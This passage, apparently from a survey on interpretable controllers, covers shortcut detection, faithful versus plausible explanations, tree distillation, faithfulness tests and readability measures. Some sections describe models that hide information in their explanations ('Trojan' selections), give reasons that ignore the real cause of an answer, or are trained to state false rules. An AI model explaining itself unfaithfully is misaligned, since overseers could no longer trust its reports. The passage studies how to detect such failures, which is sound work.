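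Without labels, one can train several copies of the model and compare their readings. If one copy learns the tank detectors correctly and another learns them inverted, at least one has taken a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, since all the copies may have taken the same one. A method called bears pushes the copies towards different solutions, and Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 copies are enough in practice.

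Overwriting a predicate's reading shows whether the action depends on it in the way the rule requires. In the tank example, replacing both inverted readings with the true values leaves every action correct, so the fault stays hidden, but replacing only one makes the action wrong in all four situations. Parisini and colleagues conclude that, in ordinary concept bottlenecks, a drop in accuracy after such corrections always indicates leakage, but good results do not rule it out. In models that represent each concept by a pair of vectors, the leakier model may even respond better to corrections.

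A different test is to change the world and check that the conditions change correctly. If someone drains tank A, in the simulator or in reality, "A is full" should become false and "B is full" should not change. The inverted detectors fail this test. The leaky detector also fails if we check its raw number, because draining tank B while A is empty lowers the reading for A from 0.4 to 0.1.

Testing on unfamiliar states, such as new combinations of inputs, can expose detectors that fit only the training data. The network without prototypes got just 5% of the sums right on mixed pairs of digits. But the tank controller has only four situations and handles them all correctly, so revealing its fault takes a new rule, such as the alarm for two full tanks. After a failure in an unfamiliar state, the individual readings also need to be checked again, because a detector that has learned the right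 meaning may still misread a tank in different light if it was trained only in daylight.

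## Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

At three on a hot afternoon, the cooling controller sets the target temperature to 30°C, and a wall display shows "Power is expensive, so the air conditioner is off." Most residents would believe this, but the controller may have switched the air conditioner off only because it was three o'clock. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that led to the decision. They wrote about language-processing programs, but controllers raise the same problem.

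They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. A convincing false explanation encourages the judge to rely on the prediction, whereas an unconvincing one might make the judge suspicious. The convincing explanation also hides the prediction's real grounds, so the defendant cannot contest them.

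Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better results on the user's task don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights would help people make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

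Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that only approximates a model loses information, so it will depart from the model for some inputs, and critics will keep finding counterexamples to every method. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for one task but not another, or for some inputs but not others. They leave it to other researchers to define the measure.

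### What remains to be tested when the rules do the work

The argument about lost information applies to approximations. If the three crisp cooling rules choose every setpoint, the printed rules leave nothing out. Jacovi and Goldberg still advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside language models that many researchers accepted as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. Crisp rules are easy to check, because one can run the printed rules on logged states and compare their actions with the controller's. Even after the rules pass, people may receive unfaithful explanations, such as prose about the rules, rules that describe only part of a hybrid controller, or a tree meant to describe a network.

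A prose explanation can add things that are not in the rules. For example, "The air conditioner is off to save money" gives a purpose, while the rule contains only a price test and a setpoint. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the steps that produced a decision from the intentions that people read into those steps. It discusses networks assembled from named blocks, where the diagram of blocks describes the computation exactly but a block may not do what its name suggests. Other researchers had called such diagrams unfaithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the diagrams show the steps correctly and that the mistake is in expecting each block to match its name.

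Explanations of hybrid controllers have more room for error. In the video game controllers of Emunds and colleagues, the rules can describe the choice of a skill, such as surfacing for oxygen, completely faithfully while the network that moves the joystick does something other than the named skill. One can test this by forcing a different skill in the same state and checking whether the movements change to match. BlendRL mixes action probabilities from the rules and the network, so the network can outweigh the rules, and an explanation that quotes only the rules would then explain the wrong action. Suppose the rules give "right" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1, the network gives "left" 0.8, and the network has 70% of the weight. The mixture gives "left" a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, even though the rules favor "right".

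A neural part can pass hidden information through a readable channel. In one design for classifying texts, a selector network picks out some of the words and a predictor network sees only those. The selector could work out the answer itself and encode it in its selection, for instance by picking early words for "positive" and late words for "negative". The selected words would then not be a faithful explanation, although researchers had regarded them as one because the predictor sees nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. They trained another network to predict the answer from only the positions of the selected words. Across three systems, it was right 52% to 63% of the time on a task with two possible answers and 35% to 42% of the time on a task with four. These results are above chance, but they don't prove that the predictors used such a code.

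### How to distil a network into a tree

A decision tree that describes a network usually comes from distillation. The obvious method is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to that data. But the data may not cover the states the tree reaches after its first mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which they presented in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. For a network and a tree, it works like this:

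1. The network controls the system for some episodes, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these pairs.
3. The tree takes control. For every state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done there.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fits a new tree to the whole collection, and goes back to step 3.

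In the general version, the network and the learner can share control in step 3, with the network's share set separately for each round. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the formula for this version.

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues prove with an example that this can rank a worse controller above a better one. In a small version of their example, the controller starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door eight steps to the left leads to a prize of 100, and the right-hand end, nine steps away, has a prize of 99. The network walks left and takes the door. A controller that always goes left agrees with the network in nine of the ten states it visits, but it walks past the door and earns 0. A controller that always goes right agrees with the network in only one of its ten states and earns 99.

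Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the steps of DAgger but weights each state by what is at stake there:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the network's expected return from state s. Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a first and then follows its usual policy. The weight of s is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions. If the expected return is 100 and the worst action would reduce it to 5, the weight is 95. If the worst action would reduce it only to 99, the weight is 1. Before fitting each tree, the program resamples its training data in proportion to these weights, so the dangerous state appears about 95 times as often as the harmless one. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best.

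The weighting also makes the trees smaller. In the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score using VIPER and one with 7,967 using DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

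A distilled tree can replace the network or explain it. If it replaces the network, only the tree's own return and readability matter, as with hardened trees. If the network keeps running, every statement based on the tree needs evidence that it also holds for the network.

VIPER is better suited to replacing a network than to explaining it. It puts little weight on states where all actions are nearly equally good, and a tree that differs from the network in those states is still a good substitute. But those states can be the informative ones for an explanation. Suppose a network changes the setpoint slightly according to the day of the week, with almost no effect on performance. A tree trained with VIPER may well not copy this habit, though an auditor would want to know about it.

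A distilled tree can have faults that the original network lacks. In the toy version of Pong, the starting position that defeated the tree did not defeat the network. In the Atari version, the network that Bastani and colleagues distilled takes images of the screen as input, while the tree takes numbers such as the position and speed of the ball. The tree's tests therefore cannot literally be steps in the network's computation, however often the two choose the same action. Kohler and colleagues observe that one can always list the tests that led a VIPER tree to an action, even if the tree is too deep for people to simulate. That list explains the tree's action, but it explains the network's action only if the network responds to the same things.

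### The hour and the price

Matching a network's actions can't show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a neural network runs an air conditioner without precooling, and electricity is expensive from noon to 6 pm every day. The network receives both the hour and the price. One decision tree sets 30°C if the price is above 1.5 and 20°C otherwise. Another sets 30°C from noon to 6 pm and 20°C otherwise. Both trees have 100% action agreement with the network on the training data, and ten more years of data under the same tariff would not distinguish them.

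Then the electricity company moves the high-price period to 2–8 pm. The trees' outputs now differ from noon to 2 pm and from 6 to 8 pm, 4 hours out of 24.

| Time and price | Price tree | Hour tree | A network that needs both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am, cheap | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| 3 pm, dear | 30°C | 30°C | 30°C |
| 1 pm, cheap | 20°C | 30°C | 20°C |
| 7 pm, dear | 30°C | 20°C | 20°C |

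The last column shows a possible network that neither tree describes, one that sets 30°C only when power is expensive *and* the time is between noon and 6 pm. An auditor who checked only the case of cheap power at 1 pm would wrongly conclude that the network follows price alone. The auditor would also need to check the case of expensive power at 7 pm to find the mistake.

As long as the tariff stays the same, both trees predict the network perfectly, so someone who only wants to forecast the setpoints has no reason to prefer one. But people often want an explanation so that they can judge what will happen when something changes. The example also shows how faithfulness could be graded. If the network follows the price, the hour tree agrees with it in 20 of 24 hours under the new tariff, or 83%. It is more useful to report which four hours the tree gets wrong than to give only the percentage.

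*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves the general point with a similar construction, in which two inputs are always equal. The model tests whether one input is at least zero, and the explanation tests whether the other is. The model and the explanation agree on every case that can occur, although they use different inputs.

They also measured how this can affect people's trust. They built a rule-based classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and generated three simpler explanations that agreed with it in 97% to 99% of cases. Each of 41 law students saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

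| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, earlier jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too wide to be explained by small groups alone. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Every group saw explanations of the same model, and agreement was nearly the same across groups, so the difference in trust came from which inputs the students could see. In a follow-up, six people could ask for different explanations of the model, including ones organised by race and gender,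 and one of them trusted it.

### Changing the inputs, or the model

To separate the effects of the hour and the price, we can set the price low at 1 pm and high at 7 pm in a simulator. Any pair of inputs that move together in the logs should be tested this way, starting with pairs where the explanation mentions only one.

One can also change an input that should make no difference according to the explanation. Neither tree tests the outdoor temperature, so if the network's setpoint moves when the outdoor temperature goes from 20 to 35 degrees and everything else stays fixed, both trees are incomplete. Conversely, one can change an input that the explanation does mention by enough to cross the threshold, and check that the action changes.

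*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes both tests for language models that explain their own answers. In one example, a model had to label the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" plausible or implausible. It chose "plausible" and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options changed places, it chose "implausible" and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options, the only thing that had changed. The example involves older language models, but it shows how a model can produce a sensible reason for either answer.

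An input may matter only in combination with others, so one has to repeat these tests in different situations. For example, if the outdoor temperature affects the setpoint only when power is cheap, a test at 3 pm, when power is expensive, will miss the effect. The result also depends on where one makes the change. Overwriting the price that the network receives shows its immediate response, while changing the tariff in the simulator also changes the temperatures of later hours, which in turn affect the network's later actions.

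Another difficulty is that the network was never trained on cheap power at 1 pm. Nothing in its training favored relying on the price rather than the hour, so its action in that state may be an accident of the random starting weights. The test is still worth running because it shows what the network will do under the new tariff. Less realistic changes are harder to justify. Setting the outdoor temperature to 200 degrees may produce a strange action that has no bearing on how the network behaves in any real summer.

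An auditor can also change the model instead of the inputs, by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and producing the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have depended on anything the network had learned. This test can expose a bad method, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A distilled tree passes easily because it copies whatever actions the random network takes, and the hour tree would pass as easily as the price tree. The test is more useful for methods that could produce a sensible explanation from the input names alone.

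### Hiding a known rule

All these tests check an explanation when the correct one is unknown. Researchers can instead train a model to follow a rule they choose and check whether an explanation method finds that rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this with 720 small language models in *Pando* (2026). Each model read a description with ten fields, such as the color and horsepower of a car, and answered yes or no. The correct answers came from a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

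One third of the models were trained to state the true rule after each answer, one third were trained to state a false rule about unrelated fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. For each model, an automated auditor built from two larger language models received ten descriptions with the model's answers, and sometimes one further source of information. The auditor then wrote a rule and used it to predict the model's answers to the remaining 90 descriptions. The table gives the auditor's average accuracy.

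| Information for the auditor | Model has no training in explanation | Model states the true rule | Model states a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

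When the model's own explanation was true, it helped the auditor more than any other source. When it was false, the auditor did slightly worse than with the examples alone and mentioned the irrelevant fields more often than expected by chance. Gradients, used as in NUDGE to find which inputs mattered, helped in all three conditions, as did a refinement called relevance patching. Circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network influence one another, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did several other methods for examining the network's internals.

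To find out why, Zhong and colleagues also scored each field with each method and examined what made the scores vary. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation came from whether the field belonged to the hidden rule. For a method that translates the network's internal state into words, only 2% came from this, while 47% came from which field it was. That method would give "color" much the same score whatever the rule, and randomizing the model should reveal this kind of insensitivity.

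Looking inside the network helps less than these comparisons suggest. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that had only the ten examples but knew that the rule was a tree, and took a vote among the trees that fitted them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Where the models stated false rules, knowing the general form of the rule helped about as much as the best method for reading the network. Relevance patching was still better at finding the right fields. With untrained explanations, its F1 score was 78%, compared with 68% for the tree vote and 62% for the auditor with examples only.

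All methods did poorly on the larger rules. When the tree used four fields, accuracy was between 57% and 61%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The planted tree describes a model's behavior but not necessarily its internal mechanism, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the networks store their rules as trees. The experiment therefore tests whether a method finds the inputs that determine the answer.

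The same design would suit controllers. One could train a network to follow the price in states where the hour and the price vary independently, then distil it using only logs from the old tariff, where the two move together. Repeating this many times would show how often distillation returns the hour tree instead.

### Language models that explain rules

Some developers ask a language model to put a controller's rules into ordinary sentences, as Luo and colleagues' INSIGHT (2024) does for learned formulas. Kohler and colleagues cautiously describe the language model's role in INSIGHT as an attempt to explain the policy.

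Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, provide an example that readers can check for themselves. Their program schedules jobs in a factory by choosing among standard rules of thumb, and one learned version reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0
    then take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0
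    then take the job with the fewest operations left
else take the job with the shortest next operation
```

LD stands for "machine load balance", but it is 0 when all machines have the same load and approaches 1 as the loads become uneven. AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. JD and ST measure how much the remaining times of jobs and operations differ.

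ChatGPT-4.1 summarised the first rule as a focus on the jobs with the most remaining work when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". The part about available operations is right, since AO has a positive weight. But if "resources" means the machines, the part about balance is backwards, because LD has a weight of +0.79 and uneven loads therefore make the program more likely to choose this rule. The variable's misleading name may have caused the error. The summary sounds like sensible factory management, so few readers would think to check it against the formula.

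Hu and colleagues propose, but haven't run, a check that might catch such errors. The explanation may mention only concepts that appear in the program, and the direction it gives for each concept's effect must match the sign of that concept's weight. The check would be hard to apply to a vague word such as "resources", because someone would first have to decide which concept the word refers to.

An explanation can also pass the check but be wrong, because the second condition matters only when the first fails. Suppose LD, AM and JD are all 0.5 and ST is 0.8. If AO is 0.1, both conditions fail and the program takes the job with the shortest next operation. If AO rises to 0.5, the second condition holds and the program takes the job with the fewest operations left. If AO rises to 0.9, the first condition also holds and the program takes the job with the most work remaining. The explanation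 "More available operations favor the job with the fewest operations left" matches the sign of +1.35, but it is false once AO is high enough for the first condition to hold.

A stricter test is to hide the formula, give the summary to a person or another language model, and ask which rule of thumb the program will choose in a sample of states. Running the program gives the correct answers with little effort. One can also reverse all the signs in the formula and ask for a new summary. The prompt that Hu and colleagues used defines every rule of thumb and every concept, so a language model could write a plausible summary from the definitions alone. If the summary stays the same after the signs change, the model probably did this.

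### When the measures disagree

Researchers have turned tests like these into many numerical measures of faithfulness, which often conflict. Two common ones are sufficiency, which tests whether the inputs in the explanation alone produce the decision, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether the decision changes when those inputs are removed.

Suppose an air conditioner switches off if power is expensive and the house is cool, or if a window is open and nobody is home. All four conditions hold. The explanation "power is expensive and the house is cool" is sufficient, because those two conditions alone keep the air conditioner off. But it scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the air conditioner also stays off if they become false while the other two still hold. The explanation "power is expensive and a window is open" is not sufficient, because those two conditions alone satisfy neither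 rule. But it scores well on comprehensiveness, because if both become false, neither rule is satisfied and the air conditioner comes on. The two measures rank the explanations in opposite order, even though the controller's rules are fully known.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of three well-known measures. They argue that the measures conflict because they test different claims, not because some of them are inaccurate. An explanation is faithful if it makes a correct claim about the model, but a list of important inputs doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the decision depends on these inputs, or that they are enough to produce it. An engineer who wants to switch the air conditioner back on needs to know what the decision depends on, while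 a sufficient reason is enough for a resident who wants to know whether it will stay off.

Experiments on language models suggest that two measures of the same explanation often disagree in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures for explanations that four models wrote in ordinary language. On one set of questions, the measures gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

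*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares measures that alter a model's written reasoning, for example by cutting it short to see whether the answer changes, with measures that intervene on the model's parameters. Training models to do better on the first kind also improved scores on the second in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the second improved scores on the first in 47 of 55, though the size of the improvement varied widely. This is compatible with the earlier result, since measures can rise together on average and still disagree about nearly half of the individual explanations. A good average score is therefore weak evidence about the particular explanation an auditor has to judge.

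In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) concludes that no single measure is enough for every task, and treats usefulness to the reader as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. For controllers built from rules, auditors can often avoid general scores by stating exactly what an explanation claims. They can then try to refute a claim such as "The setpoint depends on the price and not on the hour" by testing the controller with cheap power at 1 pm and expensive power at 7 pm.

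## How long the rules must be to do the task well

An auditor can test the claim "the setpoint depends on the price and not on the hour" with two runs of a simulator. A controller with three rules yields a handful of such claims, which an auditor can test in full, but one with a thousand rules yields thousands, and hardly anyone would read it to the end. However, a controller that is too short may do its task badly. To find out how short a controller can be and still do its task well, researchers have to compare thousands of them, too many for people to read, so they need a measure of readability that a computer can apply.

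### A stopwatch and a byte count

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled neural networks that others had trained on 16 tasks into about 40,000 small controllers. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to Atari games in which the controller receives a list of objects. The controllers were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests are weighted sums) and small neural networks. The trees came in five sizes, up to 128 nodes.

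They then rewrote every controller as plain Python code that carries out one operation after another, which they call unfolding. In the mountain car task, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. One linear controller for it unfolds into three scores:

```
left  =  0.969·position − 30.830·velocity + 0.575
coast = −0.205·position + 22.592·velocity − 0.630
right = −0.763·position +  8.237·velocity + 0.054
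take the action with the highest score
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If the velocity is −0.02 instead, "left" has the highest score, 0.71. Before unfolding, a single call to a software library does all this arithmetic, and the same call would run a neural network.

Kohler and colleagues ran the unfolded programs on identical processors and recorded the time per decision and the size in bytes. Time approximates the work of following one decision, and size approximates the work of reading the whole controller. These correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability. They argue that the usual measure, the number of nodes in a tree, doesn't clearly separate the two. Without unfolding, controllers of the same kind scored almost the same on these measures whether they had few parameters or many.

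Trees were faster than networks, but not always smaller. A tree's program has to include every branch explicitly, so a network with a similar number of parameters could take up fewer bytes. No kind of controller gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. A small network did best on lunar lander and a tree did best on Pong, by every measure used. Only sufficiently simple controllers solved Pong, perhaps because a simple controller cannot reproduce incidental behavior of the network it copies.

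None of the small controllers solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers, although some fairly readable ones solved Pong (20 numbers) and a running-robot task (17). When Kohler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict readability from features of the task, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the importance when predicting time and 36% when predicting size. The Seaquest result is weak evidence that the game has no readable solution, because only about 400 of the 40,000 controllers were for Atari games, and a better choice of inputs might have helped more than a bigger tree.

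### Processor time and human effort

A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.013 about as quickly as it checks whether a price is above 1.5, but a person can make the comparison at a glance and needs paper for the multiplication. The computer's time per decision therefore probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to follow than a formula.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. The inverted tank detectors, which report "full" for an empty tank, would get the same scores as correct ones. Clear names can even worsen a controller's score, since "future_price" takes 12 bytes and "s[3]" only four.

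Kohler and colleagues answer that their measures lead to the same conclusions as earlier studies with people, who found trees easier to understand than formulas or networks and judged trees of different sizes differently. The agreement is weaker than this suggests. Trees do better than networks when measured by time, as in the studies, but networks sometimes do better when measured by size. For that result, they cite Lipton's remark that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. Since they could cite support for either result, almost any finding would have counted as confirmation. They also defend unfolding on the ground that measurements without it would contradict one of the studies, so agreement with that study is not independent support. Finally, the studies tested classifiers, which make one decision at a time, rather than controllers.

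A controller makes many decisions in a row, and an operator might consult it at each step, so Kohler and colleagues also added up the time over whole episodes. This left the trade-offs unchanged. But they point out that in some tasks the length of an episode depends on the controller, so a controller that finishes sooner would look more readable simply because it is better at the task.

Running time is particularly misleading when the programs are in different languages. By that measure, the slow logic programs of Baugh and colleagues would have counted as less readable than the equivalent networks. The measures are safest for comparing two controllers of the same kind that use the same conditions.

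### The cost of answering questions about a controller

Another approach measures how hard it is to answer questions about a model's decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studied such questions for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Suppose power is expensive now and will be expensive soon, so the cooling rules switch the air conditioner off.

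- *Smallest change:* How few conditions would have to change to switch it on? One, "dear now".
- *Smallest sufficient reason:* What is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees "off", whatever the others are? Again, "dear now" is enough.
- *Counting:* If we know only that power will be dear soon, in how many of the possible cases is the air conditioner off? In one of two.

With two conditions anyone can answer these questions. Barceló and colleagues asked how the work grows as the model does.

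| Question | Decision diagram | Single linear test | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Count the cases | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram here is a tree whose branches can rejoin and that never tests the same condition twice on one path. Ordinary decision trees are a special case. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method for the problems with the other labels, and none exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. Researchers expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

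Counting the inputs that lead to "off" is easy with a tree, because each leaf covers a known share of the inputs and one can add up the shares of the leaves that output "off". A leaf after one test covers half of the inputs, and a leaf after two tests covers a quarter. The inputs to a weighted sum of 50 conditions don't divide up this way, and with arbitrary weights there is no known shortcut that always avoids checking a huge number of combinations. The smallest sufficient reason, however, is easier to find for a weighted sum than for a tree. One ranks the conditions by how strongly they support the output and keeps the strongest until the rest together could not reverse it.

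Networks do worst on three of the questions and tie with linear tests on counting. Whether trees or linear tests do better depends on the question. According to the abstract of *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, finding inputs that settle the output in every case is harder than finding inputs that settle it in one given case for linear models, but easier for trees and networks.

Barceló and colleagues examined whether common beliefs about interpretability, such as that trees are more interpretable than networks, have a counterpart in complexity theory, and found that many do. For some questions, their results also separate shallow networks from deeper ones. They do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. Complexity classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows, so we can conclude little from them about a particular tree with 32 leaves. They also describe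 how hard the questions are for a computer, and a reader who cannot follow the model may still get a quick and correct answer from a solver.

Proving a safety property requires answering a similar question. Bastani and colleagues report that verification scales orders of magnitude better for their trees than for neural networks. For cart pole, for example, they set out to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. They treat verification and interpretability as separate aims. Kohler and colleagues discuss the comparison between trees and networks as a measure of interpretability, but object that it is unfair because the two are checked with different software.

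Kohler and colleagues therefore timed the verification of networks only. They generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a certain region leads to an action in a certain range. A useful question of this form would be whether a lander close to the ground ever pushes itself downward. They counted only questions whose answer was no, because a safety guarantee needs that answer. Verification time rose steeply with both the size of the program and its time per decision, which they take as further support for their measures.

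The experiment provides only modest support. A network's verification time and size both grow with its number of weights, so the experiment mainly confirms that bigger networks take longer to check. It included no trees, so it cannot show whether they are easier to verify. Random regions will also rarely match a real hazard, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing a good set of questions is an open problem.

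### Does a short controller have to perform worse?

Rudin has long rejected the idea that making a model readable must make it less accurate. In 2022 Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin applied this view to reinforcement learning and, as Kohler and colleagues summarise it, showed that a small oblique tree can always solve a maze with continuous positions optimally. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. The objection is fair, though the trees are easier to interpret in a flat maze, where each test compares a weighted sum of two coordinates with a threshold and can be drawn as a slanted line on the map. A test on a weighted sum of lunar lander's eight inputs can't be drawn this way.

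*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports Rudin's side with experiments. In its learner, the actor chooses the actions and learns from the critic, a neural network that estimates how good each situation is. The critic is needed only for training, so the finished controller consists entirely of the actor's rules.

The rules form an ensemble, in which every rule that applies adds its weight to a total. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, had earlier used the same form to estimate the return of each action. An ensemble for the cooling house might contain these rules:

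- For "precool": add 3 if the future price is above 1.5, and add 2 if the outdoor temperature is above 25.
- For "cool normally": add 4 if the current price is at most 1.5.

Before an expensive afternoon, "precool" scores 5 on a hot day, so the controller chooses it over "cool normally", which scores 4. On a cold day "precool" scores only 3, so the controller doesn't choose it, even though no single rule is "don't precool if it's cold outside". A reader can understand each rule by itself, but has to add up the scores for every action to predict a decision.

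In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang and colleagues state that their method matches or exceeds representative alternatives in seven environments. An online summary of the paper lists a return of 499 out of 500 on cart pole and the best results of any method on two building climate control tasks. On a task called Postman, however, the rules scored 27 and a standard neural method scored 34, so the claim overstates the result there. The best ensemble for cart pole had 24 rules, 12 for each of the two actions. A reader may have to check all 24 to predict one decision, while a balanced tree with 24 leaves needs at most five tests. According to the summary, the study did not include an experiment with readers.

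### Copying a network with threshold rules

On the other side of the dispute, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that short rules cannot always copy a network closely. The paper's method turns a trained network into an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. When the inputs are continuous, each condition compares one input with a threshold. The method divides each input's range into B intervals that the network visits equally often, where B sets the precision. These intervals divide the possible states into a grid of cells.

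The best list at precision B differs from the network in a share of states that shrinks at least as fast as 1/B, provided the boundaries between the network's actions are reasonably well behaved and its visits are spread smoothly over the states. Threshold rules can therefore copy such a network to any desired accuracy.

Suppose a chessboard represents the network's two inputs, and the network goes left on one side of a slanted line and right on the other. The line crosses about a dozen of the 64 squares, and no single action is right everywhere in any of them. On a board of 80 by 80 squares, the line crosses about ten times as many squares, though their total area is about a tenth as large. With three inputs, the board becomes a cube and the line a plane, and the same refinement multiplies the number of crossed cells by about a hundred. With d inputs and B cells along each side, the number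 of crossed cells grows as B to the power d − 1. For lunar lander, which has eight inputs, making the cells ten times narrower along each input multiplies that number by ten million.

Garrido-Merchán describes this as an exponential number of rules. The proof itself counts cells, and one rule can cover many of them, so a particular program may be much shorter. The experiments show how the trade-off works out in practice:

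| Task | Inputs | Network's return | List at B = 2 | List at B = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 4 | 490 | about 210, with 9 rules | 480, with about 120 rules |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 | −87, with about 12 rules | −85, with about 85 rules |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 221 | −201, with about 20 rules | 155, with about 300 rules |

A dozen rules do nearly as well as the network on acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-part arm, but 300 are not enough on lunar lander. The number of inputs doesn't fully explain why some tasks need more rules, since acrobot has more inputs than cart pole but needs fewer rules.

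The ordered list format itself also hurts performance. On cart pole, decision trees beat ordered lists by about 78 points on average, even though both test one input at a time. A tree states a condition once for all the leaves below it, while a list has to repeat the condition in every rule that needs it.

The number of cells grows rapidly when tests on single inputs have to approximate slanted boundaries. If the boundaries run parallel to the axes, as in the cooling rules, a few well-placed thresholds reproduce them exactly. A weighted sum of inputs can replace many thresholds when the boundaries are slanted, as in Hu and colleagues' one-rule program for cart pole. More complex conditions can often shorten a list of rules, but they are harder to understand.

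A better vocabulary can shorten the rules without this drawback. Garrido-Merchán also trained networks on a grid game in which the player must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A typical Prolog list had nine rules, with conditions such as "facing the key" and "a path leads to the goal". Trees that tested coordinates had a median of more than 350 leaves. When the grid changed from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, the nine rules kept working and the coordinate trees scored zero. Trees with conditions like those in the Prolog list had 14 to 17 leaves and did as well as the rules, so the gain came from the vocabulary, not from Prolog.

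Such conditions can hide a lot of computation. The path condition searches for the shortest route every time the controller uses it. In a similar game, Garrido-Merchán lists eight rules, but the perception and path-finding code that defines their conditions brings the program to 133 lines. A reader who has to check those definitions must read the whole program, not just the eight rules.

### Agreement with the network and success at the task

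The theorem does not refute Rudin, because a controller can do a task well without copying any network. Garrido-Merchán uses an older result, the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford, to relate copying to performance. For a network and a rule list that each choose one definite action per state, it reads:

return of network − return of rules = 1 / (1 − discount factor) × Σ d(s) · A(s)

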